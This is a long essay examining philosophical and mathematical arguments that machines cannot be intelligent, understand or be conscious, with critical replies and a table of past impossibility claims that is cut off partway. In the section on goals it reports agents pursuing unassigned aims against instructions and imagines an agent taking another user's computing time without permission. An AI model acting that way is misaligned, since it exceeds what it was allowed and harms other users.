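The second reply is good, but it changes what "impossible" means. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever obtain a good enough model of a complex system. They say they do not claim that the system's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew its equations and starting state. Their claim about what people can discover is harder to establish than the halting theorem, under which no program can solve the halting problem, regardless of what anyone knows.

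In their third reply, they hold machines to a higher standard than people, because a brain cannot predict an open environment either. If an exact simulation of a brain did everything the brain does, it would respond to new situations as well as the brain does, so its failure to predict them would be no objection.

### How people cope

The premise that links the limits of modelling to intelligence has the same difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But evolution has prepared human brains, and so have years of learning from a limited number of past experiences. No theorem guarantees that this preparation will work in a changing world, so the statistical argument applies to brains as much as to machines. Since brains cope anyway, either the argument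 is wrong or brains have some way of coping that machines cannot share.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that brains have such a way. They are strict materialists and do not suggest that it involves anything non-physical, which puts them closer to the organicists than to Driesch. Like the organicists, they need a further reason why nobody could build a different system that does the same job.

The philosopher Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, divides their case into two arguments. Both concern models that are "adequate and synoptic", which means roughly that they are accurate enough for the purpose and that an engineer could use them to build or imitate the system. He calls the first the coping argument:

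1. No computer can adequately and synoptically model certain complex systems.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by modelling some of these systems adequately and synoptically.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument, and it has some support. The systems in question exchange parts and energy with their surroundings, and tiny initial differences can grow large. Mathematicians have also proved that some questions about such systems are uncomputable, although he notes that nobody may need to answer those questions. Approximations are often enough. The equations for several bodies moving under gravity generally have no exact solution in simple terms, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, 7 million miles away, and changed its course.

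His main objection is that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people do not cope. They can't tell whether it will be raining in their street at three o'clock on a given day next month, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If "cope" means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

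The dilemma is convincing because a defender could escape it only by naming something people do about the weather, markets or one another that requires more than an approximate model. Simon found it very hard to think of such an intellectual ability.

The second argument is that brains are complex systems of the kind in the first premise, so no computer can model one adequately, and therefore none can emulate one. Its conclusion is that brains are not computers.

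Simon replies that copying a particular brain is different from producing another example of the same kind. A simulated hurricane can behave as hurricanes typically do, even if nobody can predict which houses a real one will hit. A simulated brain might likewise have human-level intelligence without making the choices a particular person would make. He draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that people used to make music even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

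He also points out that a neural network is hard to copy without knowing its exact parameters, because a slightly stronger connection could change one decision and everything that follows. So a system can be impossible to copy from the outside and still be a computer.

These objections do not show that brains are computers, or that a computer could have whatever makes people intelligent, and Simon leaves both questions open. Whether brains are computers may not matter much for forecasting what machines will do, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without choosing its moves the way he did.

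### What Landgrebe and Smith predict

Many people take AI systems' rising scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, as evidence that general intelligence is approaching. Landgrebe and Smith give reasons to distrust these scores. One concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a program to fix, on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

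A model that remembers the answer gets a higher score than it deserves, but many of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low. When SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit such leaks, came out in 2025, leading models scored only about 23 per cent on it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, and later models have scored much higher.

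They also cite stronger evidence against the benchmarks. When researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess it, presumably because the models had seen the questions before. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, and published only the best result.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves their thesis. A bad test of an ability does not show that the ability is absent, and their claim is that no machine will ever have general intelligence. But they do make a prediction. If testers keep replacing the material and keep it out of the training data, they expect machines to fail because they cannot handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.)

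Taken literally, this claim is false. Almost any long conversation contains word sequences nobody has written before. Within two months of the paper, AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and no training data could have contained those proofs. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that models achieve measurable but more modest results on tests that resist contamination.

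They think *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) already makes the failure obvious. In that paper, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles became complex enough. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and many people would make a mistake. The rules are also completely fixed, so failure at this puzzle is weak evidence about open-ended situations.

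The same reasoning limits what the mathematical proofs show. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that their argument concerns situations without them. Conversation is a better test, since they argued in 2021 that AI models could not emulate a dialogue's shifting contexts and intentions. Only a few years later, Simon was struck by how sensitive to context language models had become, and interrogators have since mistaken one for a person. Landgrebe and Smith's most specific prediction has failed. Their general thesis remains unsettled, because those conversations lasted five minutes and no machine yet handles everything that comes up in an ordinary person's day.

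Another version of the thesis is about a machine's inner nature, so no test could refute it. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that language models have no intelligence of any sort because they do not understand what they do. The definition in the 2026 paper, an adequate response to a new situation, is about capability, and people can check whether a machine meets it.

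### A theorem about learning from examples

The cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept much of what Landgrebe and Smith reject. Their 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grants that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But it argues that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

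They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, with no errors in the data. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

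Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to do better. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, when n = 100, a margin of 1/n² is one in 10,000. If half of all behaviours are human-like, a program with that margin needs to get only 50.01 per cent right. The engineer may use any method, and the method needs to work only some of the time.

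Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable. Their proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, each example consists of n binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. The task is to determine which of two cases holds: some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does more than negligibly better than tossing a coin.

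Suppose that the engineer had a fast learning method. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. She gives the method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
2. She tests the program it produces on new examples.
3. She repeats this a number of times and keeps the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

The learning method is supposed to find a program that beats chance whenever a perfect program exists, and otherwise no program beats chance. Testing the method's program on 10,000 new examples shows which case holds. A program that guesses will get about 5,000 right and rarely more than 5,150, so one that gets 6,000 right is easy to recognise. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is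 intractable, so the engineer cannot have such a method.

A problem is "intractable", in the technical sense used here, if no fast method can solve it. A method is fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that needs n² steps for a problem of size n needs 10,000 steps when n is 100. If the number of steps instead doubles each time the size grows by one, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such solutions exist, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments of this kind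 depend on that belief.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human only until somebody tests them carefully. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could quickly make and assemble the pieces would have a fast way of making the whole.

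### Human behaviour has structure

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The proof needs a learning method that works on every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, since otherwise the engineer could not apply the method to Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is one particular distribution of situations and responses, and the proof uses no facts about people.

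To show the flaw in the proof, he replaces human behaviour with the pictures and labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those pictures, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels.

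The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn everything that a short, efficient program could do. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of its past outputs don't help predict the next one. Human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a hash function or as easy as brightness, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

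Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". SAT is NP-hard in general, but a program can solve it quickly if no condition has more than two parts. Given "x or y", making x false forces y to be true, which may force another variable, and the program follows the chain until it finishes or finds a contradiction. So showing that a particular SAT problem is hard requires examining that problem, not just citing the general result.

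Van Rooij has come closest to a reply by arguing, on social media and in the paper, that the distributions are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from them efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows gibberish that no person would produce. The paper also presents the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since the imaginary engineer has perfect data and a very low target. But the engineer's method must work on every distribution, which makes the task much harder in that respect, so the result is not a lower bound.

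Showing that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases might repair the proof. People can work through complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and a machine trained only on the questions and final answers might never learn to predict the results. But learning could be much easier if the data included the working, or a program that performs the same algorithm. Guerzhoy adds that the hard cases would have to matter to general intelligence. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and this is no obstacle to general intelligence. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

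A proof that general intelligence is out of reach would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet test every part of a picture for the same features, which suits photographs. A method might have a bias that suits human behaviour, though people might never find such a method.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy observes that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. He argues that if producing them is intractable, then either the common belief about NP-hard problems is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Evolution's success doesn't settle the matter, because it had billions of years and we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had succeeded. Children are a better example, because nearly all of them learn to talk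 and behave like the people around them within a few years. Evolution gave them brains suited to the task, but that means a suitable inductive bias exists, and the theorem is supposed to hold whatever method the learner uses.

Existing AI systems also pose a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, who say that such systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, and it predicts what people have written far more often than a random choice would. The group could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex, but then it does not settle what happens at any particular level of complexity, including the level people deal with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that even if a problem is NP-hard, people may solve a particular case by exploiting a regularity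 in it, settle for an approximation, or avoid the problem altogether.

The theorem is about imitating people, so one way to avoid it is to build a machine that is intelligent without being human-like. Many useful abilities do not require imitation. A program can learn to play Go by playing against itself, and a proof that Lean accepts is correct whether or not a mathematician would have found it the same way.

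Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be inevitable. He does not claim to have proved that it is within reach, and he leaves open whether human behaviour has enough structure for a machine to learn it.

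## Arguments that only living things can act, understand or be conscious

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, but the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that computation could not capture even a bacterium. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that organisms have a circular organisation that no computer can simulate. Some present-day critics of AI build on his work to argue that a machine cannot have goals of its own because it is not alive. Others argue that, for the same reason, a machine cannot be conscious.

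### Rosen's loop

Rosen distinguished two kinds of cause. If a process f turns a into b, so that b = f(a), he called a the material cause of b and f the efficient cause. When a baker makes bread, the dough is the material cause and the baker is the efficient cause.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, summarise his account of a cell in three equations:

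B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

Here A is food, f is roughly the set of enzymes that run the cell's metabolism, and B is the network of chemicals that metabolism produces. Enzymes wear out, so the cell needs a repair process, Φ, to make new ones. But something must also make Φ, something else must make that, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by having B, which the cell produces anyway, make Φ. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds his argument for this step complicated and treats the step as a postulate about living things.

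Whatever makes a cell's parts is itself made by the cell. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", and *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* quotes his definition of an organism as a material system with this property. A machine's parts are made by something outside the machine, as when a factory makes a computer's chips. Rosen counted a running program as a machine too.

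### Whether a computer can run the loop

Rosen believed he had proved that no computer can simulate such a loop. He called a process simulable only if a Turing machine can compute its results and halt. He also assumed that a computer model has to represent each role of a component as a separate part. Separating the roles brings back the endless series of makers, so the computation never finishes.

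Mossio and colleagues replied by writing the loop as a program. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which the same expression can be a program, an input or an output. Combining Rosen's equations gives

f = ((f A) f)(f A)

This defines f in terms of itself, which programmers often do. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. The lambda calculus has a standard operator that takes any self-referring definition and returns a program that satisfies it. Here it returns a program f that writes a program B, which writes a program Φ, which writes f.

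Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, defend Rosen by pointing out that this program need not halt. They argue that if every computation has to halt, the loop is uncomputable after all. But that is an odd requirement for a simulation. A program that simulates a swinging pendulum has no final answer and just keeps calculating the next position, and a program simulating a bacterium could do the same.

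Rubin and colleagues also appeal to the halting problem, because no program can determine for every possible network whether all its loops will close. That does not prevent anyone from simulating a particular network. They also say that the equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme, although Mossio and colleagues had also solved the variant Rosen used in his own proof.

Other defenders argue that the loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines something by referring to a collection that includes the thing itself. Mossio and colleagues deny this, and point out that even impredicative definitions can be computable. For example, "the tallest player in the team" defines a player by reference to a team that includes her, but we can find her by measuring every player. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats an organism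 as unchanging over time and independent of what it is made of.

Mossio and colleagues concede to Rosen that no computer produces its own reading head, the part that carries out its instructions. A simulated cell might go through every state of a real one, but it would still run on a factory-made chip. So today's computers lack the organisation Rosen described, but his argument does not show that they cannot reproduce an organism's behaviour.

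Protein folding is a practical test. Rosen considered it a leading example of closure, and Rubin and colleagues argue that nobody can deduce a protein's final shape from its sequence and the forces between its atoms alone. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts many such shapes accurately from the sequence. Rubin and colleagues reply that its predictions are statistical approximations, learnt from structures measured in laboratories, and do not match the measured shapes perfectly. Both points are true, but when a machine can learn to predict the result this well, its remaining errors are not nearly enough to show that folding is beyond algorithms.

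### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, interpret Rosen more cautiously. On their reading, any formal model of an organism leaves out some of its behaviour, though a modeller can always extend the model. They compare this with Gödel's theorem, but admit that the statements arithmetic cannot settle are very rare in practice.

Their own argument is about affordances, the things an agent's surroundings allow it to do. A step, for example, affords climbing. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders, or crack a coconut with one of its corners.

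1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things, as when someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the objects and properties that its designers or its training have supplied.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a new use for anything, or as they put it, "Algorithms cannot jury-rig."

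They conclude that no computer program can have general intelligence, even if it controls a robot.

The second premise is true but gives the argument little support, because finding a use does not require a list. There are about 166 million ways to choose three objects from a thousand, and pairing each choice with one of a thousand possible tasks gives about 166 billion combinations. No person has a list of them either, but someone who knows which things are hard, heavy or sharp can judge a combination when it comes up.

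Roli and colleagues themselves list the facts a program would need to open the coconut: the block has sharp, rigid corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. Language models have learnt many such facts from text and can suggest ways to use an odd collection of objects. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, often write a small program when they lack a tool they need.

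Roli and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say that a trained network's categories are still "implicitly given" by its training, so what it finds is not really new. But someone could say that about any discovery once a machine has made it. Roli and colleagues also admire the improvisation of Caledonian crows, whose solutions were presumably implicit in the birds' brains and experience. To credit the crows but not the machine, they would need a way to tell in advance which discoveries are already implicit in a system's past.

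They extend the argument to mathematics, where they think discoveries come from insights that are not algorithmic. They illustrate a change of perspective with a riddle in which 8809 equals 6 because its digits contain six closed loops. To solve it, the reader has to stop treating the digits as quantities. But a machine has since proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so either algorithms can produce the kind of insight they describe, or the proof did not require it.

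Roli and colleagues also claim that a machine's output depends entirely on its input, and that no action comes from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter on the forum post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* reads this phrase as "memory" and points out that language models have plenty, in their trained parameters and in the text of the current conversation. This reading is a little unfair, because Roli and colleagues mean the history of a system that maintains itself, but memory may be the part that matters for what a machine can do.

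### Jaeger's three differences

The biologist Johannes Jaeger develops the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which describes three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The first is that organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in a carefully regulated fluid. A membrane built from those same proteins and fats regulates the fluid. *Naturalizing relevance realization* adds that this fluid belongs to the whole cell and that no single part contains or accounts for it. A cell that stops this work dies, so Jaeger credits every organism with the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. A program, by contrast, can sit in storage for years without doing anything to maintain itself.

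The second difference is that organisms do not separate hardware from software. Engineers separate them so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read genes, and those enzymes work only after folding into a shape that also depends on their surroundings. Jaeger compares the cell to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, except that the cell operates in the physical world.

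Jaeger's third difference is between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world, because its rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and they have to work out what the problem is before solving it. Hubert Dreyfus had earlier raised this difficulty about relevance.

Each difference leads Jaeger to a claim about what machines can do and a claim about what they are.

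| Difference | Capability claim | Claim about inner nature |
|---|---|---|
| Self-manufacture | An algorithm cannot set goals | It has no goals that arise from its own organisation |
| No split between hardware and software | It can affect the world only through people or through equipment they supply | Its symbols have no direct connection to the physical world |
| A large world | It cannot handle ill-defined problems or change its frame of reference | It has no point of view, and nothing matters to it |

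The claims about inner nature may well be true of today's computers, but the claims about what machines can do follow from them only with further premises, which are weak. A robot's camera works no worse because it was made in a factory, just as a person can see well through glasses that someone else made. People also pursue many goals that have little to do with staying alive, such as proving theorems or collecting stamps, and it is unclear why acquiring such goals should require a metabolism.

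The claim that machines cannot deal with ill-defined problems has held up badly. Jaeger wrote that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity and that "there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct", but chatbots now explain puns and make their own. Agents also work on ill-defined problems. If a programmer tells an agent only that a website feels slow, the agent will look through thousands of files, decide which ones matter and propose a cause, though it may choose badly.

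Jaeger could reply that all of this still happens in a small world made up of the agent's code and data. He says that even bacteria can solve the problem of relevance, because they have "evolved mechanisms" for telling food from poison. But a bacterium's receptors respond to a limited range of chemicals that evolution fixed long ago. If evolved mechanisms can cope with a large world, Jaeger needs to explain why trained ones cannot. Landgrebe and Smith similarly need to explain how brains cope.

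### Aims that nobody assigned

Jaeger claims that even the smartest language model "cannot set its own goals" and never will. He accepts that a program can choose between tasks without being told which to do, but he thinks that its goals always come from outside and that it can act only on behalf of a person or organisation.

AI agents now routinely set their own intermediate goals. An agent asked to repair a program may decide to reproduce the fault, write a test for it, and then install the software the test needs. In 2025 and 2026, some agents also pursued goals that nobody had assigned them, occasionally against their instructions.

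Jaeger would probably answer that these unexpected aims are still derived, because they grew out of the training data, rewards and task that people chose. He already says that developers can give a model its objectives in a "very implicit and indirect manner". Rubin and colleagues make a similar argument about recent systems. They grant that agents act on their surroundings and respond to the results, and that some remember earlier sessions, but say that these systems still depend on outside objectives, training and energy.

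This answer defends the claim by changing what it predicts. Suppose an agent assigned to fix a fault runs short of computing time and takes some from another user without permission. Its aim of getting more computing time derives from the job, but nobody assigned it, and the other user loses the time whether or not the aim counts as the agent's own. The claim that a machine "cannot set its own goals" is therefore false if it means that a machine never acts on aims that people did not give it. It could instead mean that every aim has a history that leads back to people, which is probably true but does not help predict what the machine will do.

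But Jaeger does use the argument to predict what machines will do. He concludes that a general AI operating uncontrolled outside its intended environment is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry about narrow AI instead. The fact that a machine's aims are derived doesn't support that conclusion, though there may be good reasons for it.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle published the Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man in a room who receives questions in Chinese and uses a rulebook to match the shapes of their characters to other characters, which he copies out as answers. The answers look like a native speaker's, but the man does not know what any of the characters mean. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, because it too would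 only be matching symbols by their shape.

A common objection is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand any Chinese.

In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop and Nasuto, who largely agree with Searle, describe another objection to his argument. It holds that the program needs a robot body with a camera and limbs to connect its symbols to the world. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and that he would not know his replies were moving an arm.

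The thought experiment shows that a person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding what the program is about. It is less convincing about whether the whole system understands, because the intuition comes from picturing a man with a book. If a program needs a trillion steps of arithmetic to produce one word, a man doing one step a second would take more than 30,000 years. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a system would understand.

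Searle accepted that things other than natural organisms could understand. Bishop and Nasuto quote him as writing that "only a machine could think", by which he meant brains and any machine with the same causal powers. He also compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. The comparison works for storms because wetness is physical, but it works less well for arithmetic, since a simulated calculator gives real sums. People disagree about whether understanding is more like wetness or arithmetic.

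The argument implies nothing about how well a machine can perform, because Searle stipulated that the answers are perfect. Some of his allies have still used it to argue that machines' performance is limited. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) blames errors such as self-driving car crashes on computers' inability to "understand anything at all", and links understanding to applying knowledge from one field in another. Language models have since become much better at this. Bishop could conclude that they now understand something, or that applying knowledge in a new field never required understanding, but either way he would have to change his explanation of the errors.

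### Consciousness as a property of life

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) accepts that AI systems are arguably intelligent already and will get smarter, but thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In his 2021 book *Being You*, he argued that a brain's most basic job is to keep its body alive, which it does by constantly predicting and regulating things like temperature and blood pressure. Seth thinks emotions and the feeling of being a self are how this regulation seems from the inside. A computer has no body to keep alive, so on his account it lacks the basis for experience.

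This is a reasonable hypothesis about animals. It is a weaker argument about machines, because consciousness could have started with the regulation of bodies and not always depend on it. Seth claims only that consciousness is more likely to belong to life.

Bishop and Nasuto argue that consciousness requires metabolism, or something that has the same function. They regard computation as a description that an observer applies to a physical system, as when someone decides to call one voltage 1 and another 0.

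Ryota Kanai answers that the voltages affect one another regardless of what anyone calls them, so the machine's causal organisation does not depend on an observer. Bishop and Nasuto respond that two systems could share a causal organisation while only one has anything at stake in its own survival. That is true, but they still have to show that having something at stake is what makes a system conscious.

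Ron Chrisley argues that even if computation is not sufficient for consciousness, a computing machine might still be conscious, just as driving a McLaren is not sufficient to win a Grand Prix but people win in McLarens. Bishop and Nasuto accept the logic and leave open the possibility that a machine with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

None of this limits what machines can do, as *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) makes especially clear. Belrose, who used to study the inner workings of AI systems, argues that software can never be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat it, whereas an organism lives through an irreversible history. Yet she assumes no limit on how intelligent AI may become, and sees nothing to stop it from wiping out humanity and colonising galaxies. Jaeger starts from almost the same contrast, between organisms that organise themselves and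 programs that people impose on machines. But Jaeger considers such dangers unrealistic, so the contrast alone can't support both forecasts.

### A defence of machine understanding

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that most thinking and understanding do not depend on consciousness. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley does not claim that AI has phenomenal consciousness. He thinks that where understanding does depend on consciousness, it depends on access consciousness, which current models can have.

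Ordinary reading gives some support to the first part of this, since people understand Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen without consciously deliberating over it. Searle's man is in a sense the opposite case, because he is conscious of every step but doesn't understand the Chinese. If Masley is right, asking what the man is aware of may be the wrong way to find out whether the system understands.

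Masley thinks many people assume that every part of the mind depends on a conscious observer, so something without experience cannot reason either. He compares this to refusing to say that a forklift lifts things because only animals once did. "Computer" was once a human job title, and nobody now objects to saying that a laptop computes. He also argues that a machine doesn't have to do all the thinking people do to count as thinking, since he cannot think as Einstein did but still thinks.

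The forklift comparison is a good reply to anyone who says that a word for a human activity can never apply to a machine. It does not settle the dispute with Searle, because people judge lifting entirely by its result, and Searle denied that understanding can be judged that way. Current models understand a great deal if understanding means being able to use what one knows in unfamiliar cases, but their performance does not show whether they have the felt grasp of meaning that understanding may also require.

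Masley thinks this dispute is about more than words, because people who say that AI can't "really think" go on to conclude that it will never discover anything new, that it can't plan and so isn't very dangerous, or that it will fail whenever it has to reason through an unfamiliar case. These are all claims about what AI can do, and the proofs of 2026 have already refuted the first.

### Whether this is vitalism again

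These views differ from vitalism because none of them proposes an extra force. Jaeger says that organisms contain the same elements as other things and obey the same physical laws, but differ in how their processes constrain one another. According to *Integral Biomathics*, Rosen warned that lifeless systems can show any given property of an organism. These writers are much closer to the organicists, who thought that life depends on organisation, than to the vitalist Hans Driesch.

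They also make different predictions from Driesch. He thought that no arrangement of matter could develop as an embryo does, while Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates general AI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Rudolf Carnap complained that Driesch had supplied no laws. That complaint does not apply to closure itself, because Rosen gave equations for it, and Bishop and Nasuto report that biochemists have since translated his scheme into networks of enzymes. But it does apply to the step from closure to agency or consciousness, because nobody has given a rule for predicting what a closed system will do that an open one will not.

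Rubin and colleagues come closest to the older tradition. Like Erwin Schrödinger and Eugene Wigner, they suggest that understanding life may require a "new physics", and they treat whatever a computer can calculate as a special case of something broader. They open their paper by wrongly crediting Wöhler's synthesis of urea with debunking vitalism.

A better argument for the charge of vitalism is that the reasoning is sometimes the same. Vitalists pointed to something that organisms did and no known machine could do, and concluded that no machine ever would. Jaeger similarly cites seventy years of very little progress on common sense and ambiguity. But Seymour Papert made the same mistake about neural networks and was not a vitalist, so one can object to this reasoning without calling it vitalism.

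If engineers built a factory whose robots mined its materials, made its chips and replaced one another when they wore out, the factory would be an organism by Rosen's definition, even though it was made of metal and deliberately designed. It could also keep going without people, which no machine can do today. But if a current language model ran the factory, there is no obvious reason it would write, plan or prove theorems any better there than in an ordinary data centre.

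## Counting the failed, standing and unsettled claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accuse anyone who thinks a machine could never be truly intelligent of vitalism. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everybody. In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that people who expect intelligence to need something beyond ordinary mechanisms are "making the mistake of the vitalists".

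They argue that human brains produce intelligence and consist of ordinary parts, so intelligence is physically possible, and engineers can therefore probably build an intelligent machine eventually. They add that scientists and engineers have been proving similar guesses right for centuries, a record they call a "winning streak". Fire, astronomy, biochemistry and chess all once seemed deeply mysterious, and people now understand them in mundane terms.

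History matters only for the second half of the argument, the step from "physically possible" to "engineers can probably build it". Landgrebe and Smith, for example, deny that step, though they already accept that brains are physical and intelligent.

Yudkowsky has become more careful about the history. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), he called the synthesis of urea a major blow to vitalism. The supplement still presents it as a landmark but includes a note that some historians give it a small role.

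Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also use the record to answer people who call some advance impossible, pointing out that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Yet they consider the past "shaky ground" when sceptics use it to argue that AI is not dangerous. Both sides need to show that the past cases resemble the new one.

### Twenty-one claims

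In the table below, "done" means that a machine or a lifeless process has since done what was said to be impossible. "Worked out" means that somebody has shown in detail how ordinary physics or computation could do it, even if nobody has built it.

| No machine or lifeless process could... | Date | Kind of claim | Linking premise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer whatever people say to it (Descartes) | 1637 | Capability | Each reply needs its own arrangement of parts | Done |
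| cope with all the occurrences of life (Descartes) | 1637 | Capability | Each action needs its own arrangement of parts | Unsettled |
| reproduce itself (Kant) | 1790 | Capability | A power to move things cannot organise them | Worked out |
| ferment sugar without living cells (Pasteur) | 1858 | Capability | What happens only in living cells requires life | Done |
| develop like an embryo (Driesch) | 1907 | Capability | No machine stays whole when someone divides it | Worked out |
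| respond to speech as a person does (Driesch) | 1908 | Capability | A machine's parts have a fixed arrangement | Done |
| tell for every program whether it stops (Turing) | 1936 | Capability | None needed: the proof is about the task itself | Proved |
| write a sonnet from felt emotion (Jefferson) | 1949 | Inner nature | A mechanism can only signal feelings | Not testable |
| match the human mind (Lucas) | 1961 | Capability | People can see that the machine's rules are consistent | Unsettled |
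| reproduce itself under known physics (Wigner) | 1961 | Capability | Interactions in an organism are as good as random | Worked out |
| translate as well as a qualified person (Bar-Hillel) | 1962 | Capability | Somebody must write down the knowledge it needs | Done |
| make important progress with language on a digital computer (Dreyfus) | 1965 | Capability | Somebody must write down the rules of a skill | Done |
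| compute exclusive-or with one threshold unit (Minsky and Papert) | 1969 | Capability | None needed: the proof is about the task itself | Proved |
| understand by running a program (Searle) | 1980 | Inner nature | Matching symbols by shape never amounts to grasping meaning | Not testable |
| copy every quantum state (no-cloning theorem) | 1982 | Capability | None needed: the proof is about the task itself | Proved |
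| simulate an organism on a computer (Rosen) | 1991 | Capability | A simulation has to finish | Worked out |
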